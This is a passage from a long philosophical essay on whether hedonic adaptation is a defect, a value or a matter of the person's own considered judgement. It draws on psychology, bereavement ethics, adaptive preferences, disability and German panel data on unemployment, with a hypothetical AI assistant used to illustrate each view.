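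An assistant could close the gap between 20.8 and 8 in two ways. It could stop her adapting, so that the flat gave her more than she expected, or it could correct her forecast, after which she would choose the slow climb. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, a person's true utility already includes adaptation, and the only error is in the forecast of it.

A hungry shopper buys six buns because she expects to want them all, but she is full after two. Nobody would call her fullness a defect and offer to remove it. She should have eaten before shopping so that she could better predict how much she would want. By the same reasoning, people's failure to predict adaptation is not evidence that adaptation is a defect.

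A defender can reply that the woman, unlike the shopper, is disappointed. She paid for lasting delight and would still want the delight to last if someone warned her that it wouldn't. That may be true, but then the evidence for a defect is her wish that the delight had lasted. Her misprediction adds no evidence, because a woman who correctly predicted the fading could have the same wish.

Correcting forecasts is also the more modest kind of help. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) discusses "soft" paternalism, which means helping people avoid common decision errors without restricting their freedom. An assistant with the woman's records could tell her that after her last two moves her ratings were back to normal by the fourth month. Such prompts can work. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which healthy people who thought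 carefully about adaptation made predictions closer to what patients report. But people seem to expect to get used to noise and then find it increasingly irritating, so the assistant shouldn't tell her that she will get used to everything.

### Whether evolution discredits adaptation

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain how an evolutionary origin might count against a value. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone once gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have grounds for it, because the pill would have produced it even if it were false. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill: it shaped our values without tending to track what is really valuable, so we have no justification for them.

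Adaptation isn't a belief, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. It does apply if the woman or her assistant takes her fading delight as evidence that the flat is no longer worth much. Because adaptation evolved to keep her ancestors striving, her delight would fade in almost any flat, however good, so the fading is weak evidence about this one. But her first-day delight has the same kind of origin, which is a problem for a defender of removing adaptation. Debunking the month-three feeling doesn't show that the first-day delight was accurate, and an assistant would need some other way to find out how good the flat is.

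Natural selection also shaped curiosity and parents' love for their children. If that influence were enough to make adaptation a defect, an assistant would have the same reason to remove love. A defender will say that love is different because people are glad to have it. But then the test is whether people are glad to have a trait, and its origin no longer matters. The evolutionary premise is useful only for rebutting the assumption that such a widespread trait must be good for the people who have it.

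Dale and Saad worry about AI systems that take such debunking arguments too far. A system that learns to reject bias in favour of one's own species because it grew out of tribal instincts might go on to reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. They recommend building systems that err towards changing their values too little. A powerful AI that wrongly ignores a debunking argument is no more dangerous than before, while one that wrongly accepts it could become dangerous, so they would also have it seek human approval before any high-stakes action.

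They have catastrophes in mind, and allow that a personal assistant that can affect only its user might simply follow her preferences. But a smaller version of the asymmetry still applies to the assistant in the flat. If it wrongly leaves her adaptation alone, she can ask for help next month, but if it wrongly removes her adaptation, she may no longer feel like objecting, even if she would have objected before.

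### Slowing, resetting and raising

"Correcting adaptation" can mean slowing it, resetting the baseline or raising the set point. In the model of the flat, slowing adaptation means lowering the rate α. Resetting means pushing the baseline *b* back down once, after which it climbs again. Raising the set point means adding a constant to felt happiness in every month, good or bad. The table shows the effect of each on a woman who gains 4 points from the flat, keeps it for six months and then loses it. α is 0.5 unless the table gives another rate.

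| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 (flat lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −3.94 |
| Adaptation slowed (α = 0.1) | 4 | 3.6 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 | 2.36 | −1.87 |
| Baseline reset to 0 in month 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Set point raised by 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 3.13 | −0.94 |

Only slowing adaptation preserves the delight in the flat. It also eases the first month of the loss, but the unhappiness then lasts longer and totals about 19 points, compared with about 8 without intervention.

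Resetting a person's baseline renews her delight, but the delight fades as fast as it did the first time. The old woman in Gregory's children's story resets her baseline by filling her house with animals. In the model, the same method would gain nothing for the woman who left the dark flat, because the misery of a month back there would exactly cancel the renewed delight that followed. She benefits overall only if something lowers her baseline without the bad month. Photographs of the old flat might lower it a little.

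Raising the set point means her feeling starts higher, but her feeling still drops by the same 3.87 points between the first month and the sixth.

### Attempts to slow adaptation

The best-known method for slowing adaptation comes from the hedonic adaptation prevention model of the psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Sonja Lyubomirsky. According to the model, a gain in happiness fades because the change that caused it produces fewer good feelings over time and because aspirations rise. People should be able to slow both processes by continuing to appreciate the change and by varying the experiences it brings. The woman might eat breakfast on the balcony one week and plant tomatoes there the next.

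In *The Challenge of Staying Happier* (2012), Sheldon and Lyubomirsky tested the model on 481 students over three months. Students who continued to appreciate a good change in their lives and to have varied experiences because of it tended to keep more of the happiness it brought. But nobody assigned the students to appreciate anything, and cheerful people may find appreciation easier.

Experiments on pauses give firmer evidence about cause, though about much shorter pleasures. Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis reported in 2008 that a break made a session in a massage chair more enjoyable and an irritating noise more irritating. Yet people chose to avoid breaks in what they enjoyed and to take breaks from what they disliked, which would make both experiences worse. An assistant that suggested pausing a good album halfway might therefore be right even if the listener didn't want the pause. But because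 enjoyment recovers after a short break, its decline looks more like satiation than like adaptation to a home.

Gladstone, Ruberton and colleagues (2024), in *Does variety in hedonic spending improve happiness?*, studied variety on a larger scale, beginning with 527 customers of a British bank and about 202,000 of their transactions. Each person's variety score was 0 if all their spending on pleasure fell into one category, and rose as they spread it more evenly over more categories. In a later sample, two people had each spent £1,229 on pleasure in a year. The one who divided it among things like trips, gambling and pub food scored 2.19, while the one who spent much of it on cable or satellite television scored 1.33.

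Bank customers with higher scores had slightly higher life satisfaction, even after allowing for wealth and total spending. To find out which caused which, Gladstone and colleagues surveyed 993 people in Britain and 1,400 in the United States, then surveyed many of them again five months later. In Britain, people whose spending was more varied over those months were somewhat happier than their earlier answers predicted. The American study, which the researchers had registered in advance, found no such effect.

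Gladstone and colleagues also ran an experiment in which some people recalled purchases from seven categories of pleasure and others from only one. The first group said their purchases had added slightly more to their happiness (about a quarter of a standard deviation, combining the two samples). But this may show only that people believe variety makes them happier, and Gladstone and colleagues call their causal evidence mixed and inconclusive. None of their studies changed what people bought or tracked how a particular pleasure faded, so variety may add new pleasures without slowing adaptation to old ones. Their suggestion that AI recommendation systems should offer more variety is reasonable, but it goes beyond what their results show.

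Other methods change how a person thinks about a thing without changing the thing itself. *Bored?*, a review of one laboratory's experiments, suggests that people can resist adaptation this way without taking a break or looking for something new. Gladstone and colleagues describe a theory that people adapt to an event once they have explained it to themselves, so an unexplained pleasure lasts longer. If so, an assistant could prolong the woman's pleasure in an anonymous bunch of flowers by hiding who sent them, but she would be justified in being annoyed when she found out.

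The woman can use most of these techniques herself and stop whenever she likes. Nobody has to think adaptation is a defect to use them, since a person who was content for her delight to fade might still enjoy growing tomatoes.

### Pearce's proposal and the wireheading objection

The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. According to EA Forum's *David Pearce*, he would replace minds driven by suffering with minds animated by "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". People would always feel well but would feel better when things went well, so a dip in happiness would serve the purpose that pain serves now. He proposes doing this mainly by changing the genes behind the set point, which he often calls recalibrating the hedonic treadmill.

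*The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project*, an essay sympathetic to Pearce's aims, says that phrase merges the treadmill with the set point. The difference matters because the two parts of Pearce's case rest on different assumptions. His argument that wealth and social reform can't make people lastingly happier requires adaptation to be strong and nearly universal. His argument for genetic change in particular requires the set point to be largely genetic.

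Twin studies attribute 44–52% of the variation in well-being to genes, but a heritable trait may still respond to other kinds of help, as short-sightedness responds to glasses. The essay also notes that Pearce needs the treadmill to keep running after the change, since otherwise the gradients would disappear. So he isn't proposing to remove adaptation. A woman who wanted her delight in this flat to last would get a better life on average from his proposal, but the delight would still fade as quickly as usual.

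The argument for removing adaptation faces a well-known objection. If adaptation is a defect because it lowers felt happiness, the thorough cure is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's pleasure circuits directly to hold felt happiness at its maximum. The woman would then no longer need the balcony or the flat to feel happy.

Pearce replies by distinguishing graded bliss from uniform bliss. BLTC Research (1999), an organisation he founded, describes its aim as raising the floor of ordinary experience while leaving people's ability to think intact. In the model, a raised set point preserves the response to news, since gaining the flat and losing it differ by 7.94 points in the table with or without the extra 3. Pearce's site HedWeb points to hyperthymic people, whose mood is unusually high all their lives. Some of their days are still better than others, and their favourite activities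 still make them happier. They are some evidence that people can be in high spirits and still respond to events, though no intervention made them that way.

The reply works only if the woman's feelings can rise far enough above the raised set point. If the most she could feel were 5, then with the raised set point her first two months in the flat would feel the same, and even better news would make no difference. Anyone who raised the set point would have to raise that maximum as well.

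Another worry is that people with a raised mood would misjudge their lives. Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016) observes that people of ordinary mood think hyperthymic people see the world as better than it is, while hyperthymic people find everyone else unreasonably gloomy, and depressed people may think both groups deluded. This disagreement makes it hard to assume that people of ordinary mood see their lives accurately. But it doesn't show that every mood is equally accurate, and someone deciding whether to sign a lease could check her forecasts against what happened.

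Pearce's distinction answers the charge that his own proposal is wireheading, but it doesn't defend the five-step argument if that argument counts only felt happiness. By that measure, uniform maximum bliss is better than any gradient below it. Pearce needs another reason to prefer gradients, and in a passage reproduced in Qualia Computing's *Low-Dose Ibogaine for Hedonic Tone Augmentation* he suggests one unrelated to the amount of pleasure. He explains that hardly anyone is attracted to "utilitronium", matter rearranged to produce as much bliss as possible, because if someone turned him into it, the blissful result intuitively wouldn't be him. The woman might feel something similar, on a much smaller scale, about a version of herself who was still marvelling at a balcony after ten years.

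## The view that the person's own considered judgement decides

On the third view of adaptation, whether fading is something a person values or a defect in them depends on their own considered judgement. Until they have thought about it and taken a side, it is neither. The same person may also judge differently in different cases. A woman might be glad that she won't spend ten years marvelling at the balcony of her flat, but count it as a defect that her delight in her marriage fades.

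### Owning and disowning a desire

The view owes most to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. His 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" argues that persons differ from other creatures because they have desires about their desires, as lecture notes from Pomona College explain. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about a narrower kind, the second-order volition, which is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move one to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but does not want to take the drug, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

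Frankfurt compares people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict wants to resist his craving, and when he fails he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. The wanton addict has never considered whether he wants it. All of them may buy the same drug on the same days, so a value learner that studied only their purchases would infer the same values for each. If their own judgement decides, the learner should help the unwilling addict resist and leave the willing one alone. The wanton addict has no judgement to follow, so the learner could at most invite him to form one.

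Frankfurt wrote about desires that lead to action, but adaptation is primarily a change in feeling. The woman in the flat can judge her lost delight and her new desire to look at listings separately. She might be content that the delight has gone but resent the browsing, which uses up her evenings. Her assistant should then help her stop looking without trying to restore her delight in the balcony. Or she might enjoy browsing as a hobby and still miss the delight. Frankfurt's volitions cover the browsing, but the view also needs second-order preferences about feelings to cover the delight.

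### A song, a marriage and a painkiller

Most people who tire of a song don't mind and just want to hear something else. A singer who has to perform it every night on a nine-month tour may mind very much. Their enjoyment fades in the same way, so an assistant couldn't tell from the fading alone that it should play the listener something else but look for ways to keep the song fresh for the singer.

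A woman married for ten years may be sorry that she no longer feels excited when her husband comes in. She probably doesn't want the first month back in full, because she slept badly and got no work done. In the model's terms, she might like her felt happiness to fall from 4 to 2 and stay there. No adaptation rate would do that, because a rate of zero keeps it at 4 and any higher rate eventually reduces it to zero. She may also care how the feeling comes back. If she wants her excitement to be about him, a week away together might suit her but a pill would not. An assistant that recorded only that she regrets the fading would have too little information to help her.

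A patient who takes morphine for a bad back would almost certainly be glad to lose her tolerance to it, like the smoker offered a pill against hers. Frankfurt's willing addict probably would be too, since he can like wanting the drug without liking that he needs more of it to get the same effect. But the judgement still has to be informed. Tolerance protects a regular user from doses that would stop a newcomer's breathing, so a patient who lost it and went back to her usual dose could die. Her assistant should make sure she knows this before it treats her wish as settled.

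### Recovery from a death

People have mixed feelings about adapting to bereavement, even though it relieves pain. In *Love and Death*, Moller (2007) starts from research on people who have lost a husband or wife. Many recover much sooner than most people would expect, and one study he cites found that bereavement made a significant difference to depression only at two months. According to what he calls the Adaptive Theory, the best reaction to a loss is the one that most promotes the bereaved person's interests. Quick recovery would then be entirely good news.

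Moller claims that people who recover quickly have something to regret, though he doesn't argue that they should recover more slowly and accepts that most of them, all things considered, might not wish to. He first rejects the obvious reason for regret, that they never cared much about their spouses, because they made sacrifices for them and felt pain at even their spouses' minor misfortunes. Junior academics also get over being denied tenure within months, and nobody thinks they are indifferent to it.

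Moller gives two reasons to regret this resilience. The first is that it can show that people matter less to each other than they believed. If a baseball team plays just as well after a player leaves, he was less important to it than he thought, even while he was playing. Similarly, a wife who learns that her husband would soon be as happy without her, perhaps with someone else, learns something about her place in his life now. The second reason is that resilience limits insight. Moller thinks people perceive value partly through their emotions, so a widower who knows all the facts but no longer feels them can't fully take in what he has lost, even if his resilience is benign.

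For readers who care about neither, Moller imagines the Super-resilient, who would walk through fire for their spouses but, when a spouse drops dead in front of them, shrug and check what is on television. Most people find this disturbing, which suggests that something about resilience is regrettable, even if Moller has misdescribed it. He also imagines the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as deeply after half a century as after half an hour. The ordinary human response can still be regrettable in some way, even if it seems a healthy middle way between the two. Similarly, people may be better off for loving their own children more than strangers, and yet be troubled that strangers matter so little to them.

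Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder (2017), in *Grief and Recovery*, think the baseball team is a bad comparison. How well a team functions may be all that matters about it, but people also care what kind of person they become. A husband who awakened his wife's love of modern dance, or her sense of adventure, made a difference that her recovery doesn't undo. A quick remarriage doesn't show that he was replaceable in the way that matters, because she loved his particular smile and humour without ranking them against anyone else's. They add that brief but intense sadness may give lasting insight into a loss. This seems right about importance, but it leaves room for a smaller regret, since the husband might also have hoped to be needed.

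Other philosophers accept the regret but think it is about something else. Aaron Smuts, in a paper also called *Love and Death*, thinks people are dismayed more by the prospect of no longer caring than by any blindness to how much someone once mattered. Cholbi (2018), in *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, argues that grief is a long process of attention that involves anger and anxiety as well as sadness. Its aim is to put the relationship with the dead person on new terms, and the good it can bring is self-knowledge. Someone whose suffering ends early may have lost nothing, provided the grieving has achieved its aim. Marušić (2018), in *Do Reasons Expire?*, writes that he was surprised by how quickly he recovered from his mother's death. He thinks it isn't wrong to grieve less over time, but he finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that her death, the reason for his grief,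 hasn't changed.

If these philosophers are even partly right, a widower's considered judgement about his recovery will be mixed. He may want to sleep and work again, but still want to feel pain on his late wife's birthday. An assistant that asked only whether he would like to feel better would get a yes and not learn that he wants to keep some of the pain. On Cholbi's account, it might then harm him by distracting him so much that he never grieved.

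### Sour grapes

This view assumes that people's judgements are their own, which adaptive preferences put in doubt. The standard example, which the political theorist Jon Elster took from Aesop and La Fontaine, is the fox who can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and says he never wanted them. An adaptive preference like his is a change in what someone wants. Hedonic adaptation changes how having or lacking something feels, so it would have left him still wanting the grapes but feeling fine without them.

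People can adapt emotionally to a condition and still want to be rid of it. Loewenstein and Ubel describe research on patients with a colostomy, an operation after which the bowel empties through an opening in the abdomen. The patients' moods were similar to other people's. Researchers asked them to imagine that they had 120 months to live, and to say how many they would give up to have normal bowels for the rest. The median answer was 18. An assistant that concluded from these patients' moods that they were indifferent to having a colostomy would be badly wrong.

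An adaptive preference is a worse problem for the considered-judgement view, because the distortion is in the judgement itself. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) sets out the main ways of detecting one. Elster looks at how the preference came about. His objection to the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour is that the fox changed his mind without realising why. He would see nothing wrong with a fox who deliberately cultivated a taste for lower-hanging fruit. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people unconsciously give up childhood hopes of becoming great opera singers or basketball players, and are often better for it. She looks instead at what the person prefers. Her example is a set of videos that an organisation of self-employed women made to show other women their options. She says nobody would call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide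 in the house all day, so awareness alone can't make the resulting preferences trustworthy.

On Nussbaum's account, which may be right, someone else decides what a person ought to prefer. The philosopher L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), offered a test that leaves more to the person. Her satisfaction with her life counts as a measure of her welfare if it is informed and autonomous. It is informed if she would still be satisfied after learning the relevant facts, and autonomous if her standards don't come from indoctrination, manipulation or the like. An assistant applying Sumner's test to the tenant who stopped wanting a balcony after years of refusals would tell her that flats with balconies are now available at the same rent, and see whether she still didn't want one. It would also try to find out whether her landlord had spent those years telling her that people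 like her don't have balconies.

The autonomy half is harder to apply, since everyone's standards are shaped by their circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen's best-known example comes from 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows suffered more malnutrition than widowers, but only 2.5% of them described their health as ill or indifferent, against 48.5% of the widowers. The widows' answers could reflect lower standards, duller feelings or smaller wants, and the figures don't show which. The philosopher Serene Khader points out that a woman who feeds her children first may be choosing sensibly, out of love or because she'll need them to look after her later, so the widows were not necessarily fooling themselves.

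*What are Adaptive Preferences?* deals with this by distinguishing preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide to what she is owed as a matter of justice. A widow's contentment might be a fair guide to her interests and still be no reason to send the medicine to the men. Her own assistant could therefore help her feed the children first, while a system that divides a clinic's budget ought to ignore how satisfied she says she is.

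### Contentment and disability

Disabled people who say that their lives are good face the same suspicion. A critic thinks that, like the fox, they have talked themselves out of wanting full use of their bodies because they can't have it. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes believes what disabled people say about their lives. She defends what Andrić and Wündisch (2015), in *Is It Bad to Be Disabled?*, call the mere-difference view, on which disability doesn't by itself make people worse off on balance. The rival bad-difference view holds that it does. In an interview, Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer's *New Podcast Release*, the host gives red hair as an example of a mere difference and constant pain as an example of a bad one, and Barnes accepts the summary that some disabilities are more like red hair. She doesn't extend this to everything that can go wrong with a body. She writes elsewhere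 that poor health isn't just as good as vibrant health, although people can have high well-being without vibrant health.

Barnes thinks Nussbaum's test would exclude disabled people's testimony. If bodily health and integrity are on the list of central goods, anyone who prefers a life without them has an adaptive preference by definition. The test may also be circular, as *What are Adaptive Preferences?* concedes. The list is supposed to rest on reliable preferences, but preferences count as reliable only if they favour what is on the list. A critic who reasons this way can't learn from people who disagree. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Begon (2018) calls pervasive mistrust of already underrepresented groups a serious epistemic injustice, meaning a wrong done to people as sources of knowledge.

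Happiness ratings can't settle whether adaptation is a preference or a defect, because a resigned person and a flourishing one may give the same ratings. How completely people adapt to disability is a separate, empirical question. A person's response to the offer of a cure would be better evidence. Many colostomy patients would pay a lot for one, and if a blind woman says she wouldn't, that suggests she isn't merely resigned. It isn't proof, since she may have talked herself out of wanting sight when she couldn't have it.

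The information half of Sumner's test helps here, because the fox has a false belief about grapes, while the blind woman may have no false beliefs about her life. People who have never been disabled are more likely to be misinformed about it, as healthy people's guesses about dialysis showed. She is in a weaker position to compare her life with a sighted one she has never had, but her assistant doesn't need that comparison to serve her. It needs to know what she values in her life and what she would change, and she is the best available source on both.

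### Why neither moods nor choices are enough

Loewenstein and Ubel reach a similar position from economics. They contrast experience utility (how good people feel from moment to moment) with decision utility (what is good for people according to their choices and stated preferences). They worry that experience utility misses losses that people have adapted to. A government that went by mood alone might treat a rise in paraplegia as harmless. Many dialysis patients have near-normal moods but would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

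People also care about things that their mood doesn't reflect, such as meaning, or having options they may never use. Loewenstein and Ubel give the example of a wine connoisseur, who enjoys an ordinary glass less than a novice does. Judged by mood alone, her education may have been a mistake, but they suspect that most connoisseurs would refuse to go back because they would lose their ability to appreciate the finer points of wine. On reflection, she accepts less pleasure from ordinary wine because she values that ability more.

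Decision utility has the opposite weakness, since people mispredict their feelings and act in the heat of the moment. An alcoholic who has just had a drink may ask someone to keep alcohol away from him, then beg for it when the craving returns. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would discard choices made while the brain was malfunctioning. Loewenstein and Ubel doubt that anyone can yet say what counts as a malfunction. They suspect that people side with the earlier request because they have already decided that he will be better off sober.

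Loewenstein and Ubel prefer to inform people as thoroughly as possible about how various outcomes will feel, and then let them decide. This is close to the considered-judgement view, and they acknowledge that it is hard to do. Exercises that ask healthy people to think about adaptation can improve their predictions, but in one of the pair's studies such an exercise made no significant difference to how many years of life people would give up, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about more than their moods. It is also possible that the exercise changed people's predictions but they did not use those predictions when deciding.

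Their colon cancer example is more worrying for anyone who plans to ask people what they really want. Two imaginary operations each cure 80% of patients without complications. The other 20% die after the first operation, while after the second, 16% die and 4% survive with one of four complications, such as chronic diarrhoea. More than 90% of people said they would prefer each of the complications to death, but most still chose the first operation. Attempts to talk them out of it had little success. Patients' choices also vary with whether they hear about a treatment's risks or its benefits first. A person's considered judgement may therefore depend partly on who asks for it and how.

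### What a good assistant would do

Some AI researchers have proposed aligning systems with the preferences a person would have if she knew more and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this works when her preferences change because she has learned or reasoned something. They think it fails for what they call genuine value change, as when her preferences drift or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, because her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones. The woman in the flat fits this description, because she hasn't discovered anything bad about the balcony since she moved in.

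An assistant that served only her current preferences might shift them in undesirable ways. One that combined her past, present and future preferences would need a rule for weighting them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest aligning it instead with the standards of its role, which here are those of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone values. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It understands that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating them.

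In the flat example, such an assistant would show her what happened after her earlier moves, ask what she makes of it, and remember her reasons, rather than classify her fading delight as a preference or a defect. Her reasons matter because a bare preference may be superficial or fleeting, as Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. If she says, "I want to keep enjoying the balcony because I gave up a garden for it," the assistant learns much more than it would from a rating of 6.

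An assistant can use the role-based standard to decide how to behave while its user makes up her mind, but the standard is less help in deciding whether her mind has changed in an acceptable way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a good assistant to allow "normatively acceptable" forms of reflection and even drift, and they leave society to work out collectively what good assistance requires. A widow who gradually stops missing her husband has drifted, and Moller and the Preston-Roedders would give quite different descriptions of that change.

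### Which self to ask

The main objection to this view is that the judgement adapts along with the feeling. In her first month, the woman would probably say she wanted the delight to last for ever. In month three she might be mildly sorry that it hadn't, and by year ten she might find the idea embarrassing. She could be calm and well informed all three times.

Moller imagines one species, the Super-resilient, who pity ordinary humans for grieving for whole weeks, and another, the Sub-resilient, who think humans shallow for recovering at all. Each species is content with its own rate of recovery, as most humans are with theirs. If people usually approve, on reflection, of whatever rate of adaptation they happen to have, their considered judgement is not much of a check on it.

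Frankfurt faced the related question of why anyone should stop at second-order desires when there could be third-order and fourth-order ones. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he answered that when someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Scanlon notes that in later articles Frankfurt put more weight on whether people identify with their desires wholeheartedly. This may stop the regress, but it doesn't answer the objection, because adaptation often makes people wholehearted, as the fox is about not wanting the grapes.

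The best reply is to look for agreement among the person's selves at different times, each knowing what the others think, rather than privilege one of them. When they agree, it makes no difference which one the assistant asks. The morphine patient would give up her tolerance whether someone asked her before her first dose, during withdrawal or a year after she had stopped. Someone who is tired of a song probably foresaw that she would be, and didn't mind then either.

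When a person's earlier and later selves disagree, the assistant can ask whether the later self has an explanation that the earlier one could accept. A wine connoisseur can tell her novice self what she now notices in a good wine, but the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour can only repeat something false about them. The assistant can also ask the person in advance which changes they would welcome, and avoid doing anything irreversible based on what only one self wants, especially if that self is craving something or newly bereaved.

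This covers many ordinary cases, but it depends on the person having once had different standards. A woman who grew up expecting to eat last never did, so an assistant that wanted to question her contentment would need something like Nussbaum's list of goods, with the problems that brings. The reply also assumes that the assistant hasn't produced the judgement it is reporting. Asking the woman in the flat "Do you miss how you felt in the first month?" might be enough to make her start missing it.

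A person's considered judgements at different ages may still conflict after careful questioning. A bride may want her excitement never to fade, then at sixty be glad that it did, even though she fully understood her situation both times. Her assistant then has good reason not to change her feelings permanently on the basis of either judgement, but it has no way to tell which one was right.

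## How completely people adapt to gains and losses

In the model of the flat, the woman's delight eventually fades to nothing. That was an assumption, and the advice changes if it is wrong. Suppose that only a share *p* of the effect ever fades, while the baseline *b* moves as before:

*h* = *v* − *pb*

At *p* = 1 adaptation is complete. At *p* = 0.6, which matches the estimate for income that Gregory mentions, her 4 points of delight shrink to 1.6 and stay there. The ten-month totals of felt happiness for her two plans then depend heavily on *p*:

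| Share of the effect that eventually fades | Move at once | Slow climb |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 60% | 20.8 | 16.4 |
| 0% | 40 | 27.5 |

The slow climb produces more felt happiness only if more than about 93% of the effect fades. Below that, an assistant that counts only felt happiness will tell her to move at once, just like one that counts only her circumstances. The totals in the 60% row match the ones she expected when she underestimated how far her tastes would change (β = 0.4). If her adaptation were 60% complete, that forecast would have been right, and the assistant would have had no error to correct.

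Each of the three views needs an estimate of *p*. The evidence suggests that *p* varies a lot between events, in which case no single rule about adaptation can cover a flat, a marriage and a lost job.

### Lottery winners, accident victims and twins

The belief that people adapt to almost anything owes much to a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a control group of 22. As Luhmann and Intelisano report, the winners were not significantly happier than the controls. The accident victims were less happy than either of the other groups, but their average was above the midpoint of the scale, which was higher than the researchers had expected.

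In the original study, the accident victims were about three quarters of a standard deviation less happy than the controls, which is a large gap. With only 22 lottery winners, the study could also easily have missed a modest gain. Later writers simplified these results. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (subjective well-being), a 2026 chapter, quotes an influential 1984 review by the psychologist Ed Diener, which reported that lottery winners were no happier than normal controls and quadriplegics no less happy.

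The study also compared different people at a single time, so it couldn't show how happy any of them had been beforehand. Clark, Diener and colleagues, in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), point out that outgoing people tend to be happy and may be more likely to do things that cause spinal injuries. If so, the accident victims had lost more happiness than the comparison suggests.

Lykken and Tellegen made the strong claim about set points in their 1996 paper on twins, concluding that perhaps "trying to be happier is as futile as trying to be taller". They estimated that genes account for 80% of the differences between people in the stable part of happiness. A twin's happiness also predicted a person's own happiness better than social and demographic facts did.

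For well-being as a whole, Luhmann and Intelisano put the average estimate at only 30–40%. Even a very high figure wouldn't mean that circumstances have no effect, as the example of short-sightedness and glasses showed.

Some researchers still defend set points. In *A demonstration of set-points for subjective wellbeing*, Cummins, Li and colleagues used ten years of life satisfaction ratings from 7,356 people and placed set points between 71 and 90 on a 0 to 100 scale. But they repeatedly discarded ratings outside certain limits, following the logic of their theory. This method may well find the level around which a person's ordinary years cluster, though it is a poor way to find out how often people leave that level and stay away. Luhmann and Intelisano report that in other long studies, most people's life satisfaction is stable but about 20% have large and lasting rises or falls.

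### Losing a job

Better evidence comes from panel studies, which interview the same people year after year. The German Socio-Economic Panel has done this since 1984, asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, all things considered, from 0 to 10. When someone in the panel loses a job or a spouse, researchers can compare their answers from before and after.

Richard Lucas and colleagues used 15 years of these interviews, with more than 24,000 people, in *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004). People who became unemployed reacted strongly and then moved back towards their old level of satisfaction, but on average they didn't fully return to it, even after finding new work. Earlier unemployment didn't soften the reaction to a later spell, which suggests that people don't get used to it. *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, which draws on the same panel, reports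 that satisfaction falls further with repeated unemployment, although people are more satisfied at a second divorce than at their first.

Clark and colleagues, a team that included Lucas, then looked at 20 years of the panel and about 130,000 yearly interviews. They followed people who stayed unemployed, comparing each person with the same person in other years and allowing for changes in things like health and household income. These are their estimates of how far unemployment lowered life satisfaction:

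| Time unemployed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| 2–3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 |

For men, the first-year loss is nearly as large as the loss associated with major health problems, and they show little sign of recovery. The last two figures for women are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but very few women in the panel were unemployed for that long, so these figures don't establish that women adapt to unemployment.

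The two studies appear to disagree, since the earlier one found that people drifted back toward their earlier well-being. Much of the difference is probably due to whom they followed. Clark and colleagues note that if researchers track everyone who loses a job, including those who soon find another, average well-being will rise simply because people are going back to work, which isn't adaptation to unemployment.

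It is more doubtful that unemployment leaves a scar on people's satisfaction after they return to work. According to *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, the early evidence for scars didn't hold up in studies that controlled better for other differences between people. But the findings don't fit the treadmill model either. Under that model, a person's baseline would fall during a year without work, and a new job would then make them unusually satisfied for a while. The chapter reports no such temporary boost, only that satisfaction rises again when people find work.

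Unemployment looks less serious in the most recent large analysis, *Life Events and Life Satisfaction* (Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues, 2025), which modelled many events together using data from 40,121 people in the German panel. Life events often cluster. A couple may move in together, marry and have a baby within a few years, so if weddings are studied alone, their estimated effect can include the effects of the other events. Krämer told Dolan (*Happiness and life events*, 2024) that the losses from unemployment were fairly small and temporary. They were larger in the 1990s and early 2000s, when German unemployment was much higher, and he suspects that new jobs have since become easier to find. If he is right, the losses have shrunk because people are unemployed for less time, not because they adapt to unemployment more easily.

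Lost income does not explain the whole effect of unemployment on life satisfaction. When Clark and colleagues held household income constant, unemployment still lowered men's life satisfaction by about three quarters of a point. In the chapter's analysis of the 2017 interviews, unemployment lowered people's satisfaction with their household income by about 1 point and with their housing by about 0.6. The drop in income satisfaction accounted for most of the effect on life satisfaction, but an unemployed man can be unhappy with his income partly because he no longer earns it.

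### Why researchers disagree about divorce and widowhood

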